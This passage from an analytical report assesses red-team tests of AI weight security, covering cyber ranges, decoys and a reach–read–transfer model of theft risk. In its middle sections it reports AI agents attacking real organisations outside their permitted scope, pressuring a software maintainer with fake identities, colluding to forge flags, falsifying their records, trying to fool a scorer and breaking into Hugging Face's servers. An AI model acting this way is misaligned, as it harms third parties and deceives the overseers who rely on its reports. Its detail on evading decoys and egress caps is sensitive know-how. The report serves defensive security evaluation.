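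The best evidence on how the lack of defending staff affects replica tests comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which compares an AI attacker's results on the same ranges with and without an AI defender. On two simulated networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag when unopposed and none against the most effective defence. On a military-style range, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a simulated company network, however, the defender only slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

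A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times sooner on that company network, but it still lost 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. It failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out of its own systems. A replica with working alarms but no competent response could therefore be about as easy to attack as one with no alarms. These results need some caution because many of the researchers work for companies whose products they tested. Sessions on the networks of 6 and 30 machines also lasted only an hour, so a patient attacker might have got in later.

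Real organisations also differ widely in how well they respond to attacks. In August, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that two recent CISA red-team exercises had very different outcomes. A replica with an average security team might not have predicted either outcome.

Some parts of a cluster are much easier to copy than others. If a hardware device caps outgoing data, the developer can install the same device with the same settings in a replica and try to send out a dummy file as large as the model weights. The cap should behave as it would in production. But the replica can't show whether a tired analyst with many other alerts would notice the attempt, or whether a forgotten connection in the real cluster bypasses the device.

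### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). SpecterOps, the firm OpenAI hires to attack its own systems, helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network's defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on individual machines, and a separate workstation for administrators.

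AISI deliberately planted no route into the range. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it wanted to test whether models could find and exploit a route on their own in a network whose security had been reviewed by experts. This makes the range a better model of a careful company than The Last Ones, where success partly depends on finding what the builders planted.

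In November 2026 two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Some headlines gave a time of five hours, which was how long GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took, at a cost of about $50.

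The final goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. To prove it, a model had to recover the password hash of the division's main administrator account (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Such a hash is 16 bytes long. The 3.6-terabyte model from the earlier examples is 225 billion times as large, so capturing this flag required no bulk transfer. AISI had also switched off internet access, so the models could not have sent data to an outside machine.

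The result is therefore strong evidence about reaching a protected system, the second step of a theft, and no evidence about p₄. It is weaker evidence about the first step, because a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details, but AISI judged that they effectively began with a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will separately test starting outside the network and starting inside it.

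The error also shows that a replica can have accidental flaws of its own. Experts spent months on Zero Energy and reviewed its design, yet it still contained a mistake that helped the attackers. A developer that copied its cluster would probably make mistakes too, and they would differ from the flaws in production. Before acting on a capture, the developer would have to check whether the attackers' route also exists in production.

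Other conditions also favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the machines lacked security fixes issued from September 2026 onwards. A real company could have used Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in a computer's memory, but AISI turned it off because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines, which ran inside other virtual machines.

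The most important thing missing was a security team. If defenders had a 5% chance each hour of detecting and removing an intruder, GPT-6.2 Astra would survive its median 15.4 hours about 45% of the time (0.95^15.4), and GPT-6 Astra would survive its 42.6 hours about 11% of the time. The 5% is invented, and the models might have worked more quietly if an alarm could have ended the run. Even at those odds, an attacker can afford many failures at $168 a run, unless the first one leads the defenders to close the route.

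Some conditions worked against the models. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users to deceive or forgotten old systems. Thesis9 points out that the small size means fewer ways in but also less to explore. AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do, and thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve them.

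GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy in all 12 runs, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate under the same conditions is above 77%. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. An AI developer's network would differ in basic ways, since most developers train and serve their models on Linux machines and control access to the weights separately from their office Windows accounts.

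Results against real products were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level, "Elite". It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. The same model had beaten a carefully secured simulated network in every completed run, but given its failures on FrontierCyber, that record should not be read as its success rate against well-secured systems in general.

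### Tests that reached real systems

A red team can take risks in a replica on the assumption that nothing there is real. That assumption failed several times in 2026, not counting the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which seven models attacked two cyber ranges over 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

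None of these agents had to escape, because AISI had left internet access open so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named some systems they could not, but did not cover how they could use the internet. Nothing in the network kept the agents inside the replica, so the boundary depended on the agents staying within what they were permitted to do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope.

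The open connection also meant that the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. A success rate calculated from these runs would therefore be unreliable.

AISI's security staff discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. This is a rare public example of an alarm on outgoing data catching an AI agent, but the agent was apparently caught because it used an unusual channel, so the case is weak evidence about whether AISI would have noticed a large upload to an ordinary cloud service.

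In tests run by Irregular, a security firm that builds exercises for AI developers, a misunderstanding with Anthropic left the environment connected to the internet. Both companies thought it had no access, and Claude's prompt included the same claim. In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it. The model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. OpenAI reported a similar name clash in an Irregular test of its own models, but it is unclear whether this was the same exercise.

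The people in charge at AISI knew that the connection existed but misjudged how agents would use it, while nobody at Irregular had checked whether the boundary was there. The name clash is especially worrying for anyone who wants to copy an AI cluster. Leaving a connection open by mistake would be more dangerous the more faithful the replica, because a faithful replica would contain the real cluster's machine names and network addresses, and perhaps working passwords in copied configuration files. Those details could lead a red team, or an AI agent acting as one, into production.

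The incidents also provide an unplanned comparison between simulated and real targets. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed, Claude got into three real organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. Anthropic had contacted two of the three by then, and neither had noticed. This fits the idea that replicas lack the careless errors of real networks. The support is weak, though, because a simulated target may have been unreachable by mistake. Also, one model scanned about 9,000 real targets before it got into one, and a thief who wants a particular company's weights can't switch to an easier victim.

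In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 but was found only in August. It also withdrew its earlier explanation that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence against this. When researchers re-ran parts of that case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

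Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems. The same doubt applies to an AI red team's results in a replica, since a model that attacks in a simulation might hold back in a production cluster. A thief would try to remove that hesitation, so a developer can't rely on it as a defence.

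AISI now requires a specific reason before it gives a test internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block actions while a test runs. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Sealing a replica off from the internet is a sensible response, but it removes the outside machine to which a thief would send the weights. To test the transfer safely, a developer would have to put a stand-in for the internet inside the sealed environment, with a receiving machine and realistic limits on the connection to it.

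## How do flags and decoys change what attackers and defenders do?

A flag is a proxy for the model weights. The developer wants to know whether a thief could steal the weights, but it rewards the red team for capturing the flag, so the team has a reason to do whatever captures it, whether or not a thief would do the same. This applies to both people and AI agents, on live clusters and in replicas. Defenders also plant false files, but they use them as alarms, which conflicts with using them as targets.

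### Looking for a flag and looking for weights

A red team starts with information a thief lacks. It knows a flag exists and usually assumes it is reachable, so it may keep trying after a thief would have given up. It often knows what the flag looks like, so it can search for one file name and ignore everything else. It also knows it can stop once it captures the flag, because that earns the credit.

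A thief has to find the best current model's files among old checkpoints, failed experiments and smaller models, whose names may mean nothing to an outsider. The thief then has to check that the copy is complete and runs, and go back for anything missing, risking detection each time. But a thief has no deadline or rules of engagement, and might settle for a slightly older checkpoint that nobody thought to protect as a target.

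Attackers can easily neglect to check the file they have copied. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues (2020) gave 59 computer specialists two and a half hours to take a file from a simulated industrial network. For 29 of them, software on the machines gave false responses to some commands. It reported failed connections as successful and corrupted the file they needed when they copied it. Significantly fewer people in this group succeeded, and those who did took 106 minutes on average, compared with 76 in the other group. Another seven sent off a file without completing the task and may have believed they had succeeded. Most participants had no red-team experience, so professionals might have checked more carefully. But unlike a red team, which learns from the developer if it reports the wrong string, a thief is not told that a stolen file is useless.

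Researchers who study attackers sometimes avoid flags. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the Tularosa study, in which professional red teamers attacked a simulated network. The study set no flags because, although they would have made success easier to measure, they would also have changed the motivation and behaviour that the study was meant to measure.

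### Agents that went after the scoring

In July 2026 a group of AI agents pursued the proxy much further than any human red team is known to have done. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and bring back a flag as proof. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited.

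The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task without breaking into its target, so a correct flag no longer proved that an agent had the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

Most of the agents did not simply hand in these flags. They had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would read each run's record and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of agents worked on fooling this check. According to METR, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

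This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been active on the message board for several hours. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer and were less interested in stealing answers, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. In its technical report, OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers, saying the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions, as well as relevant models and datasets. In both accounts the agents wanted a better score, and OpenAI describes their actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation.

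Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The intrusion is strong evidence that AI agents can break into a real company, but they took little data. They also took a private 731-megabyte file belonging to another security benchmark, but that is only about 1/2,100 the size of Kimi K3's files.

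METR's counts are estimates, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and the records were missing a small part of the activity. The motive is better supported, since the agents whose activity was recorded often stated it in their reasoning.

An AI red team's efforts to fool the scorer do not test the security of the weights, because a thief has no scorer to fool. They can also make a capture misleading. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records it examined, all of them apparently small tests of the method. A developer that relied on the attacker's own record to confirm a capture would therefore be trusting a kind of record that agents have already learned to alter.

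Strong defences may make this problem worse. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those given impossible tasks, and capturing a flag behind very good security is nearly impossible. If a persistent AI red team captures such a flag, the developer has more reason than usual to check how. Human testers are less likely to attack their client's scoring because they have contracts and reputations to lose, though they too may look for the easiest way to the flag.

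### False files as alarms

Defenders plant decoys, such as fake passwords or fake models, because honest users should have no reason to touch them. A decoy can go unused for months, and when someone tries it, security staff have good reason to suspect an intruder.

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a type of decoy, called a canary, made for AI companies. A security engineer gets an internet address from a monitoring service, adds a few lines of code to a model file, and stores the file where no authorised user is likely to go. If an intruder copies the file and loads it, the code looks up the address. The service detects the look-up and alerts the company. Because each canary has its own address, the company knows which file the intruder took.

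The design depends on Pickle, a file format that can contain code as well as data. NVIDIA itself recommends safer formats such as safetensors, which store the numbers without any code. A skilled thief might wonder why a leading developer kept its best model in the riskier format, or might load the file on a machine with no internet connection, which would block the alert. The alert is also sent only when someone loads the file, and by then the real weights may have been stolen along with the false ones. An alarm triggered when someone reads the file in storage would come sooner, but even a late alert would be useful if the theft would otherwise stay secret.

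In May 2025 Anthropic listed honeypots, false systems set up to attract intruders, among its monitoring measures. Its ASL-3 standard also called for "laying traps for potential attackers". The company did not say whether any of these traps imitated model weights or whether its red teams had ever triggered one.

A test with a known flag can miss the value of decoys. Suppose a developer stores the real weights in one folder and keeps nine decoy folders that look the same from outside. A thief who picks at random has a 10% chance of opening the real folder first, and otherwise sets off an alarm. A red team that knows the name of its flag goes to the right folder every time. The decoys would make the thief 90% less likely to get through this step unnoticed, but they would not affect the test.

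Decoys would help less in practice, because weights are hard to imitate. A convincing decoy would have to appear terabytes in size, and production servers would have to seem to use it. Even then, it would not fool an employee who works with the real files.

### When one file does both jobs

If a developer attaches an alarm to the flag, a capture counts as a success for both sides. The red team gets the string, and the security staff get an alert that might have let them stop a real thief. A report has to include both the capture and the alert to show how far the team had got when it was detected.

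Defenders who know which file is the red team's flag may also watch it more closely than they would watch the weights, and the test will then overstate their chance of noticing a thief. The rules for testing banks deal with this by keeping the exercise secret from the defenders.

Knowing about a test can also make staff less alert. On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity in its research network. Staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents had taken control of a shared internal service, and they kept using it until it failed on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline the next day and fixed the flaws it had found. It resumed its security tests on 7 July, and the agents found another way out within days.

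OpenAI's staff explained the alarm correctly but underestimated what it meant. A thief who knew about a planned red-team exercise could exploit the same habit by breaking in during it.

### Whether decoys work against skilled attackers

The Tularosa study provides some of the best evidence on human attackers. Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of the same network, which had 50 real machines. For half of the groups, the researchers added 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but could not be broken into. They also warned half of the groups that the network might contain deception, whether or not it had decoys. The analysis by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues covers 123 people.

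| Group | People | Successful attacks reported, on average | Average time to first decoy alarm | People who tried to log in to a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | n/a | n/a |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | n/a | n/a |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 21 minutes | 22 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 12 minutes | 11 |

(The paper also gives a combined average of 1.4 successful attacks for the two groups with decoys, which doesn't fit the separate figures.)

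Everyone who faced decoys set off an alarm before reporting a success on a real machine. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

The alarms are limited evidence of how well decoys would work against a real attacker. The most sensitive kind went off when a single packet reached a decoy, and half the machines were decoys, so almost any search of the network would have triggered one. An insider who knew where the weights were would not need to search and might not trigger any. The test also had no defenders to respond to the alarms, and participants faced no real consequences if caught.

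The evidence is weaker for file theft, the outcome closest to weight theft. Thirteen people in the groups without decoys took valuable files, compared with six in the groups with decoys. The p-value was 0.055, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper's discussion calls the difference significant. The files contained things like passwords and system settings, so the study did not test whether decoys would interrupt a transfer of terabytes.

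Participants who were warned about deception set off their first decoy alarm sooner than those who were not, apparently because some went looking for the deception. In the group that was warned but had no decoys, some participants blamed their failures on deception that did not exist, though the warning had no statistically significant effect on the group's performance. Companies may therefore lose less than they think by admitting that they use decoys. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90% of organisations in British government trials preferred to keep their decoys secret.

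AI attackers can recognise decoys much more often when they are told which signs give them away. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found that AI agents correctly identified 19% of honeypots without this information and 97% when their instructions included it. The honeypots were well-known open-source programs, so a developer's own decoys might be harder to recognise. Still, a state preparing to steal weights would probably study decoys first, so tests with a red team that has not done so may overstate how well decoys work.

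A decoy's location also affects whether an attacker uses it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set a small AI agent to steal records from a simulated service that was leaking a real access key. The agent ignored the decoys placed nearby, took the real key and got the records. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model, 20 in each of three conditions. The agent stole the records in every session with the leak open and in none with the leak closed. There were also no thefts when a decoy key replaced the leaked one, but in 19 of those 20 sessions the agent used the decoy, and the system identified and blocked it. Closing the leak prevented the theft, and the decoy added only detection. Twenty sessions are too few to rule out a success rate of up to 16%, and a stronger model might have found another way in.

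In a separate trial, a legitimate AI agent already had the correct key but used the decoy anyway, and the system blocked it too. This weakens the assumption that honest users leave decoys alone. AI developers have many agents inside their own networks, so decoy weights may set off more false alarms there than in a company where only people handle the files.

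## What follows when a flag is captured, or is not, and which tests would show more?

When a red team captures a flag, the developer wants to know how likely a real thief would be to steal the weights. That likelihood can be broken into factors, and the capture is evidence about only some of them.

### Reach, read and transfer

For any one route out of the system,

chance of theft = reach × read × transfer

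Reach is the chance that an attacker gets to a system that holds the weights. Read is the chance that an attacker who has reached the system can read the weights in usable form. Transfer is the chance that an attacker who can read the weights gets them out before the defenders step in. In the earlier notation, reach combines p₁ and p₂, read is p₃ and transfer is p₄. The factors don't have to be independent, because each is conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier steps. But all three must describe the same attacker, so a developer can't multiply the reach of a state's best hackers by an amateur's chance of transfer.

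Suppose, with invented figures, that an outside attacker has a 50% chance of reaching the weights at each of two developers, A and B, and an 80% chance of reading them once there. A has a hardware cap on outgoing data, so the attacker has a 2% chance of then transferring the weights out. B has no cap, and the chance is 90%. The overall chance of theft is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.8% at A and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% at B.

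A red team sent to capture a small flag beside the weights would succeed half the time at either company. A captured flag is therefore equally consistent with a 0.8% chance of theft and a 36% chance. The table shows what an observer who starts with even odds on whether the company is A or B would learn from various tests.

| Result of one test | How often at A | How often at B | Chance afterwards that it is B |
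|---|---|---|---|
| The team captures the small flag | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The team starts beside a full-size dummy and gets it out | 2% | 90% | 98% |
| The team starts beside the dummy and fails | 98% | 10% | 9% |
| The team starts outside, reads the weights and gets a dummy of the same size out | 0.8% | 36% | 98% |
| The team starts outside and fails | 99.2% | 64% | 39% |

The last row shows a weakness of the most realistic test. An attack that starts outside usually fails before the transfer begins, so its failure is little evidence of whether the cap works. A failed transfer test is much stronger evidence, because the team spends all its time trying to move the data out.

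The difference also affects what a developer should do next. After a capture, a developer would naturally close the route the team used. If that lowered reach at B from 50% to 40%, the chance of theft would fall from 36% to 29%. A cap as good as A's would lower the chance of theft to 0.8%.

Sorting published results by factor gives the following table.

| Result | Factor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
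| Two OpenAI models took over the research division in AISI's Zero Energy range | Reach, in a replica | Everything after reach |
| CISA's 2022 team came within one machine of a sensitive system | Reach | Whether more time would have been enough |
| The same team sent out a gigabyte of mock data and nobody reacted | Transfer, at a small volume | Whether terabytes could follow |
| OpenAI set agents to break out of its own training environment | Transfer, but only the search for an exit | How much data an exit would carry |
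| APT1 took 6.5 terabytes from one victim | Transfer, from an ordinary company | Whether the same would work on a closely watched weight server |
| Brown and colleagues calculated an 83% chance of completing a slow theft | Transfer, on assumed figures | Reach and read, which they take for granted |

None of these is a measurement of transfer on an AI developer's production cluster.

The formula covers one route at a time. If the chance of theft over the network is 0.8%, and a dishonest employee has an independent 5% chance of carrying a disk out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.992 × 0.95, or about 5.8%. Improving the network cap further would then reduce the combined chance very little.

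### What a failed attack shows

A red team's failure to capture its flag is weaker evidence of security than many people expect. If a red team has a success rate of p in each of five independent tests, the chance that it fails all five is (1 − p)⁵. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 45%, so after five failures the developer can rule out only success rates above about 45% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 failures in a row, and ruling out rates above 1% would take 299.

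Those numbers matter because some definitions of good security are statistical. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, counts weights as secure against a class of attacker if the defences have a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt to steal them within two months. Showing this with complete attacks alone would take 59 two-month attacks that all failed, or almost ten years of testing if they ran one after another. At the highest level, each attack would also have to imitate an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

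The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and the system stays the same. A team that attacks five times with the same tools and habits may overlook the same weakness each time. In the worst case, its five failures provide no more evidence than one, which rules out only success rates above 95%. Developers also fix things between tests, so the five results may come from five different systems.

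Above all, the bound applies only to attackers like the testers. Sella Nevo of RAND gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a company that lets someone attack it for 30 minutes and concludes that it is safe for five years. A real adversary can also try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the defenders learn nothing from the failures, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds.

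The reason a team fails to capture a flag is often more informative than the failure. CISA's team ran out of time before reaching one sensitive system and could not get past a passcode at the other. Only the failure at the passcode is evidence that a particular control works, since running out of time is evidence about the length of the exercise.

Testing only the transfer of weights out of the system is a quicker way to get a useful bound on the chance of theft. That chance is the product of the chances of completing each step, so it can't exceed the smallest of them. If a developer made 59 independent transfer attempts through one exit, each representative of what a capable thief would try, and all failed, it could be 95% confident that the chance of theft through that exit was below 5%, even for an attacker certain to reach and read the weights. Making 59 attempts is feasible because each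 takes hours or days, while a full intrusion takes months. Repeating one failed method 59 times would count as a single test, so the attempts would have to use different methods.

### Does access matter more than transfer?

How much a captured flag should worry a developer depends partly on whether an intruder with deep control has effectively stolen the weights or still has the hardest part to do. People disagree about this. Several authors each make part of the case for the first view, though most of them also want limits on outgoing data.

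Brown and colleagues argue that compression can reduce a theft from months to days, but an intruder whom nobody has noticed may be able to wait months anyway. The usual objection is that the model will be out of date by then. Rinberg and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on checking replies, write that a leak lasting months or years may leave the thief with a model no longer valuable. Nevo disagrees where the danger is misuse. He told Rodriguez and Harris that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it doesn't matter much that the developer has a better one a few months later. He added that even in a contest between states, a stolen model might put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

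Brown and colleagues also tested a defence against thieves who steal a model's weights gradually. The developer regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces taken on different days don't fit together. They found that an attacker could undo the transformation for a single layer with only tens of training steps, though recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder. The defence may therefore slow a thief down, but it can't be relied on to prevent gradual theft.

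An intruder with an administrator's powers might also switch off the egress limit that slows the transfer. This is a real danger if the limit is a rule in software that the same administrators maintain, since it would then protect the weights only from people who lack those powers and are less able to steal them.

Other routes may avoid the cap at the edge of the data centre. Nevo's example of 50 employees with read access to the weights points to one, since any of them might copy the weights to a disk. The cap also doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to scale this back.

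Finally, the intruder may not need to take anything. Someone who controls the inference servers could run the model there without monitoring. This is less serious than theft because it ends when the defenders find out, but it could still do a great deal of harm.

That last concession comes from the fullest argument on the other side, Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Greenblatt proposes capping the total data that leaves an inference data centre, so that even an intruder who controlled all the servers inside could not send out more than the cap allows. The device that counts the data can be very simple, which makes it easier to secure than thousands of servers running complicated software. A developer could therefore trust the cap without trusting anything behind it, which is the main attraction of the idea.

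Other authors make the same point. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg and colleagues note that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues treats a hardware cap as the protection that remains when attackers have bypassed everything else. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, stresses that almost nobody, even among a developer's researchers, needs direct access to the weights. He compares weights to the private keys behind secure websites, which companies routinely keep safe while billions of people rely on them.

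Nevo also partly shares this view. He suggested letting researchers run any code on the weights through an interface that returns at most 100 bits per second. At that rate, copying the 3.6-terabyte model from the earlier example would take about 9,100 years, or about 285 years if the data were first reduced 32-fold.

Greenblatt put the chance at about 25% that a cap could cheaply guarantee that thieves would have to break in physically, and at about 60% that limits on uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. To show that the idea was plausible, he imagined a future model that takes up 100 terabytes and writes a short book for every person on Earth. If the developer could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, all the books would come to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. But an experiment he reported reached only somewhat less than 1 bit per token, and at 1 bit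 the books would be as large as the weights.

Models have also stayed smaller than Greenblatt expected. Ten terabytes is more than six times the size of Kimi K3's published files. In a later note, he called the strategy "somewhat less compelling" because of the trend towards smaller models, though he pointed out that developers can save a lot of traffic by not sending users the model's hidden reasoning.

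The two sides disagree mainly about how likely an intruder who already has deep control is to get the weights out. On their own arguments, the chance should be small if the intruder can't alter the cap, if every fast exit is subject to it, and if it is too low for a compressed copy to get out while the copy is still worth having. An isolated research cluster could probably meet all three conditions. A chatbot service that sends terabytes of text and pictures a day fails the last one unless it also checks its replies, so a captured flag there is closer to a theft. None of these authors draws the line in quite this way, and it doesn't cover employees who carry the weights out on disks.

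Access clearly matters more in the theft of algorithmic secrets, the methods a developer uses to train its models, because these may fit into a few lines of code. Dean compares stealing one kilobyte of them with stealing two terabytes of weights. He calls the difference a million-fold, but it is two billion-fold. A red team that brings back a one-kilobyte flag has moved as much data as a thief of such secrets would need to, so a developer may learn more from a small-flag test about the security of its secrets than about the security of its weights.

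### Designing better tests

Testers would get better evidence by measuring the factors separately and then checking that the results hold when an attacker has to complete every step in turn. The designs below combine published advice with the reasoning above. No developer appears to have reported running all of them.

**An access test** measures whether a team can reach the weights and read them. The team attacks the production systems from outside, then completes the hash challenge described earlier by reading random parts of the weight file without removing them. Nevo's advice to Rodriguez and Harris fits this test well. The team needs cyber, physical and human-intelligence skills, and permission, within reason, to try breaking into buildings and manipulating employees. The security staff should not know about the exercise.

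No company can pay for an attack as large as a state's, so Nevo suggests giving the testers privileges instead of resources. They might start with stolen credentials, a description of the defences, or a few cards that each let them overcome one system as if they had found an unknown flaw in it. The developer can't dismiss a successful attack as unrealistic, because the cards represent things that a stronger attacker could obtain.

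Nevo also wants the testers' pay to depend on their results, including whether they stay hidden. He has heard organisations say that their red teams always get in but the defenders always notice. Detection is reassuring only if the team was trying to avoid it, and many teams earn their reputation by getting in.

**A transfer test** starts where the access test ends. The developer places the team on a server that holds weights, gives it the powers a successful intruder would have, and asks it to move a dummy through the real exit. The team should also try to raise the cap and to bypass it, since the dispute over access depends on whether an intruder can do either.

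The team can test a strict cap in less time than the theft it prevents would take. The one-year cap from the earlier example lets out just under 10 gigabytes a day. The team can send data as fast as possible for 24 hours while the developer measures how much arrives at an outside machine. If much more than 10 gigabytes arrives, the cap doesn't work. The team could run a test this short on every exit.

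The right size for the dummy is harder to settle, because a thief could compress real weights before sending them, while the team must send every byte of a random dummy. Random bytes don't compress because there are 2ⁿ different files of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ files that are at least k bits shorter. A compression program that can restore its input exactly must give each file a different compressed version, so it can shorten fewer than one file in 2ᵏ⁻¹ by k bits or more. For a saving of ten bytes, that is less than one file in 600 billion trillion.

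A fair test may thus need a dummy only a fraction of the model's full size. For the 3.6-terabyte model, the 14-fold reduction discussed earlier gives a dummy of about 257 gigabytes, and a 32-fold reduction gives one of 113 gigabytes. A developer could run the test at all three sizes, but should base its security claim on the smallest copy that a thief would want. If the developer already stores the model at 4 bits per parameter, a thief could shrink it less, so the dummy should be closer to full size.

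An open-weight model of frontier size might be better still. The developer could put something like Kimi K3 behind the same controls as its own weights and let the team compress it, send it out and run it elsewhere. The test would expose no secrets and would include the computing that a thief has to do inside the network, which random filler can't test. Brown and colleagues suggest that a thief could do this work in small pieces to stay inconspicuous.

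The team could cheat by downloading the same model from the internet, so the developer would have to mark its copy. The watermark that Brown and colleagues tested could be used for this, if the developer first checked that it survives heavy compression.

**A timed detection test** measures how long the defenders take to notice and stop a transfer. The developer records when the first byte leaves, when an alarm goes off, when a person understands it and when someone cuts the connection. The time from the first byte to the cut limits how fast any exit can safely be. If staff took four hours in the slowest test, an exit faster than about 62 megabits per second would have let out the whole 113-gigabyte copy before they cut the connection.

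One run isn't enough, because the speed of a leak determines which defenses are tested. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish between leaks that finish before any person can act, leaks over days or weeks that give staff time to respond, and leaks over months or years. At 100 gigabits per second, the compressed copy would be transferred in nine seconds, so a test at that speed tests the automatic controls, while a test over several days tests how staff respond.

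Slow leaks are the hardest to test, and the published models provide the least information about them. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1% daily chance of detection and called that value highly situational. A developer could replace it with a measurement by running many small leaks of dummy data at once, from different servers. Suppose the defenders detected three leaks in a combined 300 days of leaking. That would suggest a daily detection rate of 1%, and a thief who needed 188 days would have a 15% chance of finishing undetected. With only three detections, however, the rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%, which puts the thief's chance anywhere from under 1% to 68%. Narrowing that range much would take a larger test, but even this rough result would be better than a guess.

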